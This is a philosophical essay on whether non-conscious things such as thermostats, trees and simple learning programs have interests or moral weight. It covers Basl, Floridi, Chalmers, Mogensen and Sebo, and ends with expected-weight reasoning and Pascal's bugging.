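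Many philosophers deny that anything without consciousness can have a welfare. Basl assumes that they are wrong, without trying to refute them, to give machines the best possible case. He does offer some support for the idea that welfare depends on more than mental states. Sam and Sham lead identical lives, except that Sham's wife is secretly unfaithful and he will never find out. Sam plausibly has the better life, though neither man feels any difference. Similarly, a smoker may have an interest in quitting even if he has no wish to quit. But all three men have minds, and Basl himself doubts that authenticity, which Sham's marriage lacks, could improve the life of a being without attitudes. The examples therefore give little support to the claim that something can be good for a thing that feels nothing.

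Gardeners value weed killer precisely because it is bad for weeds. Basl uses this example to argue that when we say acid is bad for maples, we don't just mean that we would be sorry to lose them. He admits that ordinary speech is only a starting point. The biocentrist still has to explain what makes something good for a weed, without reading our own preferences into the plant or choosing an answer arbitrarily.

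Basl thinks the most promising answer comes from natural selection. A heart could be healthy without making its rhythmic noise, but not without pumping blood, so pumping must be its function. On the account of function that Basl adopts, this is because our ancestors' hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for making noise. Selection has no aims, but it explains why a part exists and therefore what the part is for. A maple's parts and processes also have functions of this kind, which together serve its survival and reproduction. Something is in the maple's teleo interest if it promotes those ends, and against it if it frustrates them.

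With machines, we can appeal to the designer's purpose instead. A thermostat controls the heating and also clicks when its switch moves, but the designer put the switch in to control the temperature. A silent thermostat can therefore work perfectly, while one that clicks without controlling anything is broken. The designer's purpose gives us a reason why the open window is bad for the thermostat on that January afternoon, since the cold air prevents the device from keeping the room at the set point.

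Basl derives a thing's teleo interests from where it came from, whereas McCarthy and Dennett ascribed a goal to the thermostat based on what it does. If the switch rusts solid, treating the thermostat as wanting a warmer room no longer helps us predict anything, but its function is still to regulate the temperature. Basl says that most artifacts are organised towards ends, so even an inactive thing like a corkscrew would have teleo interests. His account therefore covers far more than simple optimizers, and someone who thinks that agency is what matters would have to add that the thing must pursue its end.

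Learning programs complicate this because their ends could come from their designer or from their training. Suppose a lecturer rewards a tic-tac-toe program for winning but deliberately chooses its other settings so badly that it keeps losing, to show her students what failed training looks like. The program acquired its few good habits because they led to wins, but she built the program as a whole to lose. Basl relies on selection for organisms and intention for machines, and it is unclear which determines whether another loss is bad for this program.

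One may also doubt that serving a thing's ends is good for the thing. Basl mentions arguments by Behrends and Rosati that calling something "good for" a plant in this sense only means that it helps to achieve some end. Striking a match achieves the match's purpose but destroys it, and nobody thinks this is good for the match. Salmon that die after spawning raise a milder version of this problem for biocentrists. David DeGrazia denies that plants have interests at all. Basl does not settle whether these arguments succeed. If they do, machines are not moral patients, his term for beings whose welfare we must take into account. He argues that we can disregard machines' teleo interests even if the arguments fail.

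The philosopher Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which evening primroses produced sweeter nectar within three minutes of being played a recording of a flying bee. He says that the good the plants seek does not derive from our perspective as observers, but he holds that agency does not matter without sentience. He presents this as a reasonable decision about where to put a boundary, not as a discovery. In his view, concern for agency belongs to human social life, and there is less motive for extending it to organisms whose agency is so different from ours.

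### Whose ends are they?

Goodpaster, Taylor and Gary Varner all wanted moral consideration to extend to plants but not artifacts. The usual reason is that a thermostat's ends belong to its maker. People build thermostats because they want warm rooms, and if nobody wanted one, it is hard to see what would be lost when the temperature fell. Basl thinks this objection conflates two ways a machine's ends might be derivative.

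Machines exist only because we have a use for them, a feature Basl calls use-derivativeness. The same is true of crops, but a drought would be bad for a field of corn even if the farmer who planted it had since abandoned it. If we cleared a forest and replanted it with the same species, the new trees would have the same interests as the old ones.

We also cannot explain a machine's ends without mentioning somebody's intentions, which Basl calls explanatory derivativeness. He compares this to a parent who strongly influences a child's choice of career. We might be unable to explain the child's ambitions without mentioning the parent, but a promotion would still benefit the child. He adds that human intentions helped shape many organisms. Modern dogs are partly the result of what early humans wanted, so if ends explained by someone else's intentions do not count, biocentrists will have to exclude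 some organisms from moral consideration too.

The child is a poor comparison because the child has a mind and wants the promotion. The dogs and the corn are harder for biocentrists to explain, but breeders worked on organisms that already had ends. The wild ancestors of corn survived and reproduced before anyone farmed them, whereas a thermostat had no ends until a designer supplied them. A biocentrist could therefore say that our intentions may redirect a thing's ends but cannot create an interest where there was none.

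This fallback has trouble with synthetic life. Suppose a chemist built a maple from scratch, molecule for molecule identical to a wild one. Acid would seem just as bad for it as for the wild maple, though all its ends came from the chemist. If so, maples impress us because of what they do, whatever the source of their ends. The biocentrist might reply that a maple maintains itself, while a thermostat warms a room and does nothing to maintain itself. That would exclude the thermostat, but perhaps not a robot that recharged and repaired itself. The biocentrist would also have to give up the original objection, because it would no longer matter who made the thing.

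Basl concludes that if non-sentient organisms have teleo interests, then so do machines without minds, a claim he calls the Comparable Welfare Thesis. Because the thesis is conditional, someone who is certain that maples have interests should accept that thermostats have them too, while someone who is certain that thermostats have none should conclude the same about maples.

In a later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl uses the comparison to argue against biocentrism, on the grounds that biocentrists cannot exclude artifacts without being arbitrary. The argument resembles the thermostat objection to Kagan, with life in place of agency, and it too relies on the premise that artifacts do not count. A biocentrist who already accepts unequal weights, as Attfield does, could reply that artifacts count for almost nothing and still hold that maples count. But biocentrists have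 always said that a maple has moral standing because it is alive, and this reply would require them to give up that claim.

### Everything that is information

Luciano Floridi's information ethics extends moral value even further. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), Floridi argues that we can regard anything that exists as an informational object, and that every such object has at least a minimal intrinsic value, even if it is not alive, has no function and pursues no goal. Pebbles and computer files both qualify. Other considerations can easily override this value, but it entitles the object to some respect by default. Floridi calls the basic evil in his ethics entropy, meaning the destruction or corruption of informational objects, not the quantity that physicists measure.

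Floridi's view gives the thermostat moral standing but does not obviously give it a stake in the temperature. The open window does not destroy or corrupt the device, although smashing it with a hammer would be very slightly bad. For Basl, both the cold and the hammer frustrate the thermostat's ends. Floridi's view offers little support to anyone who thinks goals matter, because the thermostat's standing does not depend on its having a goal.

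Assigning minimal value to everything is also a poor guide to action. Melting a thermostat down for scrap destroys one informational object and creates another, and we can't tell whether the exchange was a loss just from knowing that both have some value. Basl leaves room for views like Floridi's. He explicitly does not rule out that machines have some kind of intrinsic value, and asks whether they have a welfare that we need to take into account.

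### What "practically irrelevant" means

Basl answers that even if machines have teleo interests, those interests are practically irrelevant. "You may recycle your computers with impunity," he writes. This need not mean that the interests have negligible weight, because one can be entitled to ignore an interest for other reasons, such as not knowing what it is or never coming into conflict with it.

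Basl uses an argument from ignorance only for psychological interests. Even if a chess computer is conscious, we have no idea whether it enjoys or hates doing what its programmers made it do, and no way of finding out. Here he distinguishes what is permissible from what is excusable. He imagines a woman who buys a car after careful thought and later accidentally runs over the President of the United States, which sets off a series of wars. A utilitarian may have to say that buying the car was wrong, but nobody should hold her responsible. We are in a similar position with any feelings that our computers have. The argument doesn't show how much weight the computer's interests have, because we would have an excuse even if its suffering were terrible. It also doesn't apply to teleo interests, since we usually know what a machine is for.

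Basl first argues that our interests rarely conflict with the teleo interests of machines, because we mostly use machines as their designers intended. Conflicts would be rare however much those interests weighed. There are exceptions, and Basl himself notes that a driver who often brakes hard is using the brakes for their proper purpose while wearing them out. Recycling a working computer is a clearer exception, since the computer will never again do what it was made to do. The open window is another, if someone in the house likes fresh air.

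Basl must therefore also argue that our legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests. One of his examples is a person who does not want children and takes steps to become infertile. Her reproductive organs have ends of their own, yet her preference rightly takes precedence. But she is deciding about her own body, so the example does not show that one being's preferences outrank the teleo interests of another. Similarly, people may refuse medicine they need, but it does not follow that they may withhold it from their neighbours.

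His second example does involve other beings. Biologists grow a million trees and then destroy them, because doing so will teach us something about the origins of plant life, and there are no harmful side effects. Basl judges the experiment permissible. Suppose the knowledge is worth 10 units, and each tree suffers a total setback, of size 1. If the benefit has to outweigh the trees' combined loss, then

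1,000,000 × weight of one tree × 1 < 10

and a tree's weight must be below one hundred-thousandth. The 10 is invented, but any other figure would also give us only a ceiling. The example is compatible with a weight of zero and with a very small positive weight, and it does not tell us what to say about a trillion trees. (It may also make the biologists look more innocent than they would if they felled a million wild trees, since these trees would not have existed without the experiment.) When Basl says that psychological interests "always" win, he goes beyond what the example supports and adopts a ranking rule, on which one kind of interest comes first however much of the other kind is at stake.

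To tell a tiny weight from no weight, we need a case in which no psychological interests are involved. Basl considers two that come close. In the first, somebody destroys a million computers or trees for no good reason. Basl replies that hardly anyone wants to do this, and that it would be wrong for so many other reasons that we could not tell whether the interests of the trees or computers added to the wrong. In the second, a spectator who does not care which of two chess computers wins wonders whether to intervene to help one of them win. Basl says that we do not face this situation, because people run such matches for science and education.

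These replies are reasonable guidance on how to treat the machines we own, but they do not settle whether the machines count. A passer-by might be able to close the open window without effort, with nobody's comfort or heating bill at stake. The passer-by would then have a reason to close it only if the thermostat had some weight, however negligible. Basl does not say whether it has negligible weight or none. He concedes that someone who objected to destroying the million trees could accuse him of begging the question, and that he has little to say in response.

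Low weight is still the most natural reading of the million trees, but Basl does not explain why teleo interests should weigh so little. Tomasik can say that a thermostat feels almost nothing, and Attfield can say that a tree lacks psychological complexity. Both explanations make a being's weight depend on its mind, which is awkward for anyone who has argued that interests do not require one. Basl holds that, as far as the machines themselves are concerned, we may do largely as we please with machines that are not conscious, however complex they become. On this view, a program that heated an entire city would have far more elaborate ends than a thermostat, but those ends would still give way to any legitimate wish of ours.

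## The case for exactly zero

Basl leaves the question open, but most philosophers would say that a thermostat has no moral weight at all, and few of them feel any need to argue for it. Anyone who rejects the accepting reply does need an argument, though, and it has to show that the thermostat has no interests at all, because the reply's defenders already believe that its interests are tiny. The defenders can also use Tomasik's gradual removal of capacities to challenge anyone who puts the thermostat at zero to name the feature that first gives a system some moral weight.

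### Consciousness as a requirement

Consciousness is the most popular answer. Chalmers tests it with zombies, imaginary beings who resemble us as closely as possible but experience nothing. If a runaway trolley could hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human, and he is fairly confident about this. But someone who gave zombies a low weight could make the same choice, so he tries a more extreme case, between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. If zombies count for nothing, we should save the chicken however many zombies die. Chalmers finds his intuitions about this case "quite unclear", and he says that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

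The intuition that consciousness matters a great deal is therefore much stronger than the intuition that nothing counts without it. Most people would probably save the chicken over a planet of thermostats without hesitating. But this does not show that consciousness is the reason, because thermostats, unlike zombies, also cannot talk, make plans or beg for their lives.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, offers another explanation for the hesitation over zombies. We may want to preserve a rainforest or a painting because conscious beings value it, without thinking that it matters for its own sake, and he suspects that zombies are similar. A person who feels a slight pang at throwing out a working thermostat could likewise value it without thinking that it matters for its own sake.

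Consciousness may be necessary for moral weight because, as Chalmers speculates, only a conscious being can find anything meaningful, and a thing has to be something to us before it can be valuable to us. This would explain why the thermostat's weight is zero and not merely small, since the cold room is nothing to the thermostat. However, Chalmers leaves open that forests and zombies might have a partial kind of welfare that is not anything to them. Someone who thinks thermostats count a little could settle for this partial kind of welfare.

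The claim that thermostats have no experiences is also less obvious than it looks. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers responded to a proposal to model conscious experience with small connectionist networks, which are made of simple linked units. If we can learn about consciousness from a network with five units, he reasoned, we can also learn about it from one with a single unit, and then we might as well ask what it is like to be a thermostat. He looked for a requirement that would rule the thermostat out. Requiring an ability to report experiences would rule out dogs and cats too. Requiring an ability to think about experiences seemed too strict, because we can experience the fringes of our visual field without thinking about those experiences. Complexity alone would not rule the thermostat out unless somebody could say what complexity made possible.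 Telling things apart and using the result to control behaviour seemed most essential to colour vision, and even a very simple system might do that. He concluded that it was "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

Some of this is teasing, and Chalmers also thought that Lloyd's reasoning had gone wrong somewhere. Still, he in effect put the defenders' challenge to himself and could not name the feature. He is also tentatively attracted to the view that any kind of experience is enough for partial moral status. Anyone who accepted both ideas would have to take seriously the possibility that thermostats have moral standing. The consciousness requirement gives thermostats zero moral weight only if we add a theory of consciousness that excludes them.

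Smithies has a stricter requirement, the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure. In an example of his that Chalmers discusses, a blob on the ocean floor has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing more. Smithies judges that it has no interests, because we cannot make its life go better or worse. Mogensen says much the same about a similar creature in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. A thermostat that faintly sensed hot and cold but liked neither would be in the blob's position. On Smithies's view it would count for nothing even if it were conscious. (Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial status, though he is open to being wrong.)

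### Wanting without minding

Shelly Kagan would object that a being can have desires without feeling anything, and that it matters whether those desires are fulfilled. Mogensen (2024) examines this argument in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*. On a desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, our lives go well to the extent that we get what we want. Most philosophers accept that we can want something while we are not thinking about it. If some beings could have desires without ever being conscious, the theory seems to imply that their lives could go well or badly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this is true of some AI agents, but Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that they have not adequately defended that conclusion. Corporations might qualify too, since many philosophers think that a company can literally want something, though Mogensen notes that we do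 not feel sympathy for Samsung.

Mogensen thinks the argument relies on too simple a version of the desire theory of welfare. Following the philosophers Sumner and Heathwood, he distinguishes behavioural desire, being motivated to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect attractive. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You have done what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but you have also made a small sacrifice, because eating the pizza appealed to you more than being polite did. Mogensen concludes that only attitudinal desires plausibly contribute to welfare, and that they involve a positive emotion or something like one, or at least a disposition to have it.

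A thermostat has at most a behavioural desire: it acts to bring the room to 20°C, but it does not welcome the warmth. On Mogensen's view, such desires contribute nothing to welfare, so the thermostat's interest is zero. He reaches this conclusion without assuming that welfare requires consciousness.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a human being in much the same position. Radioman has a brute disposition to turn on radios, and doesn't do it to hear the news or to enjoy himself. Smithies thinks Radioman has no good reason to turn them on and does not really want to. Chalmers thinks he does want to, and that this gives him at least some reason. If Chalmers is right, a bare disposition can matter a little. But Radioman is conscious, and Chalmers does not share the intuition that desires without feeling would be enough to give a zombie moral status.

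Mogensen's own requirement is less strict than it may sound, because he thinks there may be emotions without consciousness. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but did affect how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank. Mogensen also reinterprets Kagan's story in which a scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan thinks cutting it open would be wrong because the robots are agents. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are responding to the pleading and the anger, since breaking up a corporation doesn't provoke the same reaction.

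In the interview, Mogensen adds that the interests of a being with emotions but no consciousness might matter much less than ours. He finds this view intuitive but is unsure whether to believe it. One could therefore give Kagan's robots a low weight and still give thermostats none.

Defenders of the thermostat can ask where emotion begins. Mogensen cites experiments in which a shadow repeatedly passed over fruit flies, as if a predator were approaching. The more often it passed, the more the flies moved and hopped, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. An on-off thermostat shows no such build-up, but some modern thermostats keep a running total of how far the room has been from the set temperature. When a window has been open for a long time in cold weather, they run the heating harder, and the effect can last after the window is closed. Defenders can argue that if lasting, graded arousal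 is a sign of emotion in a fly, it could be one in these thermostats too.

One answer is that the flies' state also affected other behavior. Hungry flies, in effect, took it into account when deciding whether to return to food. The thermostat's running total affects only the heating, which is all the thermostat controls. Many theories also hold that emotions involve registering changes in one's own body, whereas a thermostat measures the room. Its low-battery warning might count as an exception. An ordinary thermostat lacks both features almost entirely, but these answers don't establish how much of either feature a being needs.

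Objective-list theories of welfare might allow that a thermostat has some welfare. They hold that some things are good for us whether or not we want them, and they often include knowledge. On McCarthy's account, the thermostat by the open window correctly believes that the room is too cold. But as Mogensen explains in the interview, these theories may count only knowledge of important truths, such as whether there is a God, and exclude things like phone numbers, which are closer in importance to the temperature of a room.

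### What richer agency adds

Thermostats might instead count for nothing because they have too little agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes three levels of agency, each including the one before. Intentional agents set and pursue goals using beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agents can also endorse or reject their own beliefs and desires. Rational agents can also ask whether their attitudes and actions are justified and adopt principles to live by.

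Intentional agency matters most to whether a thermostat's moral weight is exactly zero, because the report connects it with welfare. If a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, then a being with no desires has nothing that could go better or worse. But the report's rough description of intentional agency fits a thermostat fairly well. It requires states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do, and that together convert perception into behaviour. The temperature reading, the set point and the switch could fill those roles. Someone who denies that a thermostat is an intentional agent would have to insist that the states be mental, which raises the question of what makes a state mental, or stress that an intentional agent sets goals as well as pursuing them, whereas a thermostat's goal is set by its user.

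Reflective agents also have desires about their desires. On some views, a desire becomes more fully our own when we endorse it on reflection. The thermostat has no view of its set point, so someone worried about it in the cold room could leave the window open and turn the dial down to 10. The room would then be at the temperature the device was "trying" to reach. Changing a person's desires to suit her circumstances might wrong her even if it left her satisfied, because she may have cared about what she wanted before. The thermostat would keep no attachment to 20 degrees after the dial was turned, which suggests that it never had a stake in that temperature. Simple animals are a problem for this argument, though, because many of them may also be unable to reflect on their desires.

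If moral claims came only from social contracts among rational agents, a thermostat would have no claims, since it cannot even slightly understand or keep an agreement. But babies can't either, and few people would accept that babies count for nothing.

According to the report, each of these three levels may be sufficient for moral standing, but none is presented as necessary. So a being could fall short of all three, as thermostats and tic-tac-toe learners do according to the report, and still have more than zero standing. A sceptic who puts them at zero must also claim that standing requires at least intentional agency.

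*Artificial Persons*, a more recent and more demanding proposal, has the same limitation. It adopts John Rawls's idea that a person needs two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and argues that neither requires sentience. One objection is that a machine without feelings has no more of a good than an Excel spreadsheet, which is no better off for calculating a profit than a loss. The paper replies, in part, that overruling an agent that can specify and revise its own idea of its good would be paternalistic. That reply doesn't apply to a spreadsheet or a thermostat, which has no such idea to overrule. However, Rawls was describing what makes someone a full and equal member of society, and a being could fall far short of that and still count for something, as most people think animals do.

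Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, do propose a necessary condition. (This is Brett Kagan, a scientist, not Shelly Kagan.) They sort systems by how they turn inputs into outputs. The simplest systems have no memory. Others have a memory but follow a fixed rule. The most sophisticated change the rule itself as a result of their own activity, and only these can be agents. In simplified notation, where I is the input, R the response and T the rule that connects them,

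R(now) = T(now) applied to I(now), plus noise

T(next) = G applied to T(now) and R(now)

G is a procedure for updating the rule. A tic-tac-toe learner has one, because it may respond differently to the same board after losing a game. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, so its rule never changes with experience.

The lower levels are less clear. Kagan and colleagues put classic on/off thermostats in the class without memory, but they put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in the class with memory. McCarthy's thermostat seems to belong in the class with memory. At exactly 20 degrees its heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down, and they treat this kind of dependence on the past as a sign of memory. The "thermostat" in their simulations alternates on a fixed schedule whatever the input, so it is more like a timer. These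 differences don't affect the main result, since all these devices follow a fixed rule.

A thermostat completely lacks the feature this condition requires, but it is hard to see why that feature should matter morally. The paper's example of an adaptive system is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. If adapting were enough for moral standing, that component would have it and a thermostat would not. Kagan and colleagues do not claim that adapting is enough even for agency, and they mostly set aside questions of moral status. The condition would also exclude a tic-tac-toe program that stopped learning after its training. Tomasik's example of the elderly woman suggests that a person can lose the ability to learn without losing moral standing.

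The adaptive component does show that a sharp boundary need not involve a jump. Numbers in its equations control how fast it adjusts its sensitivity. If they are all zero, its rule stays fixed, whereas if one is a trillionth, the rule changes, but too slowly for anyone to notice for a very long time. So the boundary is exact even though systems just on either side of it behave almost identically. If moral weight depended on the rate of adaptation, it could be exactly zero for a fixed rule and rise smoothly from there. The challenge to name the first feature that makes a difference is therefore less serious than it sounds, because the first difference may be very small.

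### Damage without harm

Before asking whether a thermostat meets the requirements above, one could doubt that the word "interest" applies to it. Shelly Kagan wrote that a plant obviously has an interest in getting water, or would at least be harmed without it. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) replies that this is too hasty. He argues that we can damage a car or a painting but cannot harm it, and that the same may be true of plants and of animals that feel nothing.

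Kagan's supporters could say that a plant differs from a car because it has a natural goal, or telos. DeGrazia is not certain that natural goals exist. He adds that if they did ground interests, a car's function would be an equally plausible or implausible basis for saying that the car has an interest in getting oil. DeGrazia uses this comparison to cast doubt on plant interests, while Basl uses it to extend teleo interests from plants to machines.

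If he is right, the thermostat differs in kind from a being with very little at stake, just as a dented car doesn't belong at the low end of a scale of injuries to drivers. In the formula for a being's contribution, the size of the thermostat's interest would be zero, so the result would be zero for any weight and any number of thermostats. The open window is an especially clear case because it doesn't even damage the thermostat, which will work as well as before once somebody closes the window.

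The distinction between damage and harm cannot settle the matter by itself, because English speakers do say that frost harms plants. DeGrazia therefore appeals to theories of wellbeing, particularly mental statism, the view that how well off we are depends only on our mental states. He does not defend this view at length, but he argues that Kagan cannot just assume it is false. This challenges Kagan's claim about plants but does not establish that plants or thermostats have no interests.

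Mental statism also has well-known problems. It implies that Sham, the deceived husband in Basl's example, is as well off as Sam. But a sceptic about thermostats needs only the weaker claim that a being must have some mental states before anything can be good or bad for it. Someone who thinks Sham is worse off can accept this claim, since Sham has a mind.

The defenders' challenge then becomes a question about where minds begin. Chalmers had trouble drawing a line between thermostats and conscious beings, and a line between things with and without mental states could be just as hard to draw. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* mentions access consciousness as a less demanding alternative to experience.

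That 2025 paper explains that a state is access conscious, roughly, if it is poised for direct control of thought and action. A thermostat's reading directly controls the device's only action, but the device has no thoughts for the reading to control.

### Vague boundaries and clear cases

None of these requirements has a precise threshold, but a concept with a blurred boundary can still have cases that clearly fall outside it. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. Similarly, nobody can name the year in which Latin became Italian, but Cicero did not speak a little Italian. Defenders of a tiny weight therefore cannot rule out zero for the thermostat merely because the requirements are vague.

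If the challenge showed that a thermostat has some moral standing, it would also show that everyone is bald to some degree. Tomasik might accept that, as he accepts that a turtle is very slightly a mammal. For anyone else, the comparison removes one reason to think that a thermostat's weight must be above zero, and it supports Muehlhauser's side of his dispute with Tomasik.

Chalmers raises a harder version of the challenge against anyone who bases moral standing on feelings. He imagines Vulcans, conscious beings with goals and projects but no pleasure, pain or emotion, and compares them with people whose joys and sorrows are extremely faint. If these people matter about as much as anyone else and Vulcans don't matter at all, a tiny difference in feeling makes an enormous moral difference. If these people matter only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than those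 with a wider one, a view Chalmers calls monstrous.

Letting weight rise gradually from zero avoids the sudden difference, but it seems to lead to the conclusion about unexcitable people. One could reply that a being needs some feeling to have interests, while the size of its interests depends on other things, such as how much its projects matter to its life. Then the sudden difference returns, because gaining the slightest feeling would give a Vulcan a full set of interests. This problem is serious for a theory of Vulcans but less so for a theory of thermostats, because a thermostat with the slightest feeling would still have only one simple goal, so its interests could be very small even if they began suddenly.

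The comparison with baldness is limited because everyone agrees that baldness depends on hair, but people disagree about what moral standing depends on. A thermostat is a clearer case on some views than on others. If standing requires experience, Chalmers's search for an excluding feature should leave us less than certain that a thermostat has none. If standing requires caring about how things turn out, the case for zero is stronger, since we know what every part of a simple thermostat does and have no reason to think that any of it amounts to caring. If the relevant feature is learning, tic-tac-toe learners are harder to dismiss. Someone unsure which requirement is correct may therefore think that zero is the most likely weight for a thermostat without being certain of it.

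## A small chance of mattering instead of a small weight

Someone who thinks a thermostat probably has no moral weight, but isn't certain, still needs a policy for how to treat it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, describe two policies from *The Moral Circle*, a book by the philosopher Jeff Sebo. On the precautionary view, if a harm might occur, we should assume that it will. On the expected weight view, we multiply:

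expected weight = probability that the being counts × its weight if it does

On the figures in their review, an insect with a 10 percent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience has an expected weight of one ten-millionth. A thermostat with a one-in-a-billion chance of counting as much as a person has an expected weight of one billionth. We earlier gave the same weight to a thermostat that certainly counts a little, and the passer-by may leave the window open in either case.

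Taken literally, the precautionary view requires us to treat any thermostat that might be our equal as if it were. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means this, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will occur. *Ethics of uncertain sentience* also lists Sebo's "incautionary principle", which permits us to treat a being as if it felt nothing while we are unsure. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo suggested giving some consideration to every being that might matter, and more to those likelier to matter. If he could save only one of two lobsters from a burning house, he might choose the one made of flesh over the one made of silicon chips because it is a little likelier to be sentient, a preference that can be expressed numerically as a difference in expected weight.

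### Why the chance might not be zero

*Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo 2022) argues that moral standing might extend to far more kinds of beings than we usually suppose, so we should give some consideration to quintillions of beings. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) argues that while we don't know which theory of consciousness is right, a microbe's probability of sentience may be astronomically low but should not be zero. Each of us has direct access to only one mind, and theories about other minds disagree widely. Higher-order theories, which hold that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, exclude many beings, while panpsychist theories include them all. Sebo discusses insects, microbes and AI systems, but the same reasoning would apply to thermostats.

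Panpsychism may give thermostats less support than this suggests. Birch points out in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that most contemporary panpsychists attribute only very simple elements of experience to particles, so they need not believe that rocks feel pain, and they still have to explain how these elements combine into a single subject. Even if every atom in a thermostat had a glimmer of experience, the thermostat itself might have none, and a glimmer would not be enough for the cold to bother it. This lowers the probability that thermostats matter, but not to zero, because we also don't know how experiences combine.

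However, "not zero" is a weak claim, since one in a thousand and one in a trillion trillion both satisfy it. Putting the chance that thermostats count as low as one in a billion requires a good deal of confidence that they don't. Suppose we give the agency-based view a 1 percent chance of being right and, if it is right, a 1 percent chance that a thermostat's goal is enough. The thermostat then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of counting. Sebo also mentions surveys in which more than 10 percent of philosophers lean towards very permissive theories of consciousness, including some that require only simple information processing. Someone who gave those philosophers' opinions much weight could not easily justify a figure as low as one in a billion for the chance that a thermostat counts at all, though they might for the chance that it counts as much as we do.

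### Ten billion thermostats

For a single device, a tiny weight and a tiny chance of mattering can give the same expected weight. The distinction matters when there are many devices. Suppose there are ten billion thermostats, each with an expected weight of one billionth of a person's. The expected total is the weight of ten people, but it can arise in at least three ways.

| Ten billion devices | Expected total | Chance that the total is zero |
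|---|---|---|
| Each certainly has a weight of one billionth | 10 | None |
| Each has its own separate one-in-a-billion chance of a weight of 1 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| All share a single one-in-a-billion chance of a weight of 1 | 10 | 99.9999999 percent |

The second row works like a lottery in which every thermostat holds its own ticket. About ten of them would probably win, and the rest would count for nothing. But thermostats of the same model don't differ in any way that could make one of them matter and its neighbour not. We are uncertain because we don't know which theory of moral standing or consciousness is true, and the true theory will give the same verdict on all of them. The third row is therefore the realistic one. (Different models might have different chances. If learning is what matters, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits could count while a plain one does not.)

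Suppose all ten billion thermostats are about to suffer a total setback, of size 1, and we can prevent it only by imposing a total setback on one person. Someone who maximises expected value will impose it in all three cases, because the expected loss is ten for the thermostats and one for the person. In the first case, the sacrifice certainly prevents a greater loss. In the third, we ruin a person's life and almost certainly achieve nothing, though there is a very small chance that we save the equivalent of ten billion people.

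Risk aversion is not by itself a reason to ignore thermostats, because its effect depends on which risk people want to avoid. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck distinguishes several kinds of risk aversion. People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes will favour numerous animals of doubtful sentience even more strongly than they would on expected value alone. Those who most want their actions to make a difference will favour animals whose sentience is more certain. For thermostats, the first attitude makes a small shared chance of mattering more pressing than a small certain weight, because the worst outcome is much worse, and the second makes it less pressing.

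### Pascal's bugging

Sebo calls an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle "Pascal's mugging". In that puzzle, a mugger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You don't believe him, so you refuse, and he promises larger and larger sums. You trust each promise less than the last, but if the sums grow fast enough, the expected payout eventually exceeds $10. Under standard decision theory, you should then hand over the money.

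In Pascal's bugging, microbes take the place of the money. Each has an astronomically low chance of being sentient, and would have very little welfare if it were. If there are enough of them, their expected welfare can still exceed that of all the larger animals, and a utilitarian would have to put them first, other things being equal. Sebo compares this with a tiny chance of creating an enormous number of happy people in the distant future. The calculation is the same, although the doubt is about whether those people will ever exist rather than whether they would be sentient.

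Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory, just as he accepts his "rebugnant conclusion" that a huge population of insects could be better than a small population of humans. He also considers avoiding it by giving up part of utilitarianism, such as the requirement to maximise total welfare, or by giving up fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what we do. In practice, we might also set microbes aside if we had no knowledge of their welfare or no power to affect it. Sebo warns that this works only if we have none at all, since having very little knowledge or power would add a step to the calculation but might not change the answer.

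Whether ignorance could excuse us from helping thermostats depends on why they might matter. If they might matter because they might feel something, we don't know whether they would like or dislike a cold room. Basl raised much the same difficulty about chess computers. If the two are equally likely, the possible benefit and harm of closing the window cancel out, and the expected gain is zero however many thermostats there are. But if thermostats matter because they have goals, we know exactly which temperature would help. So, at least for thermostats, the agency-based view is more vulnerable to Pascal's bugging than sentientism is.

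### Ignoring tiny chances

The most direct solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, because such a man does not worry about it. Sebo told 80,000 Hours that some people who work on risk would ignore no probability above zero, while others set the threshold anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 quadrillion. He and Robert Long used 1 in 1,000 in a paper on AI systems, partly to make their argument acceptable to sceptics. Sebo calls that figure semi-arbitrary and considers it far too high. He thinks that if there had been a 1 in 100,000 chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, Oppenheimer should at least have considered it.

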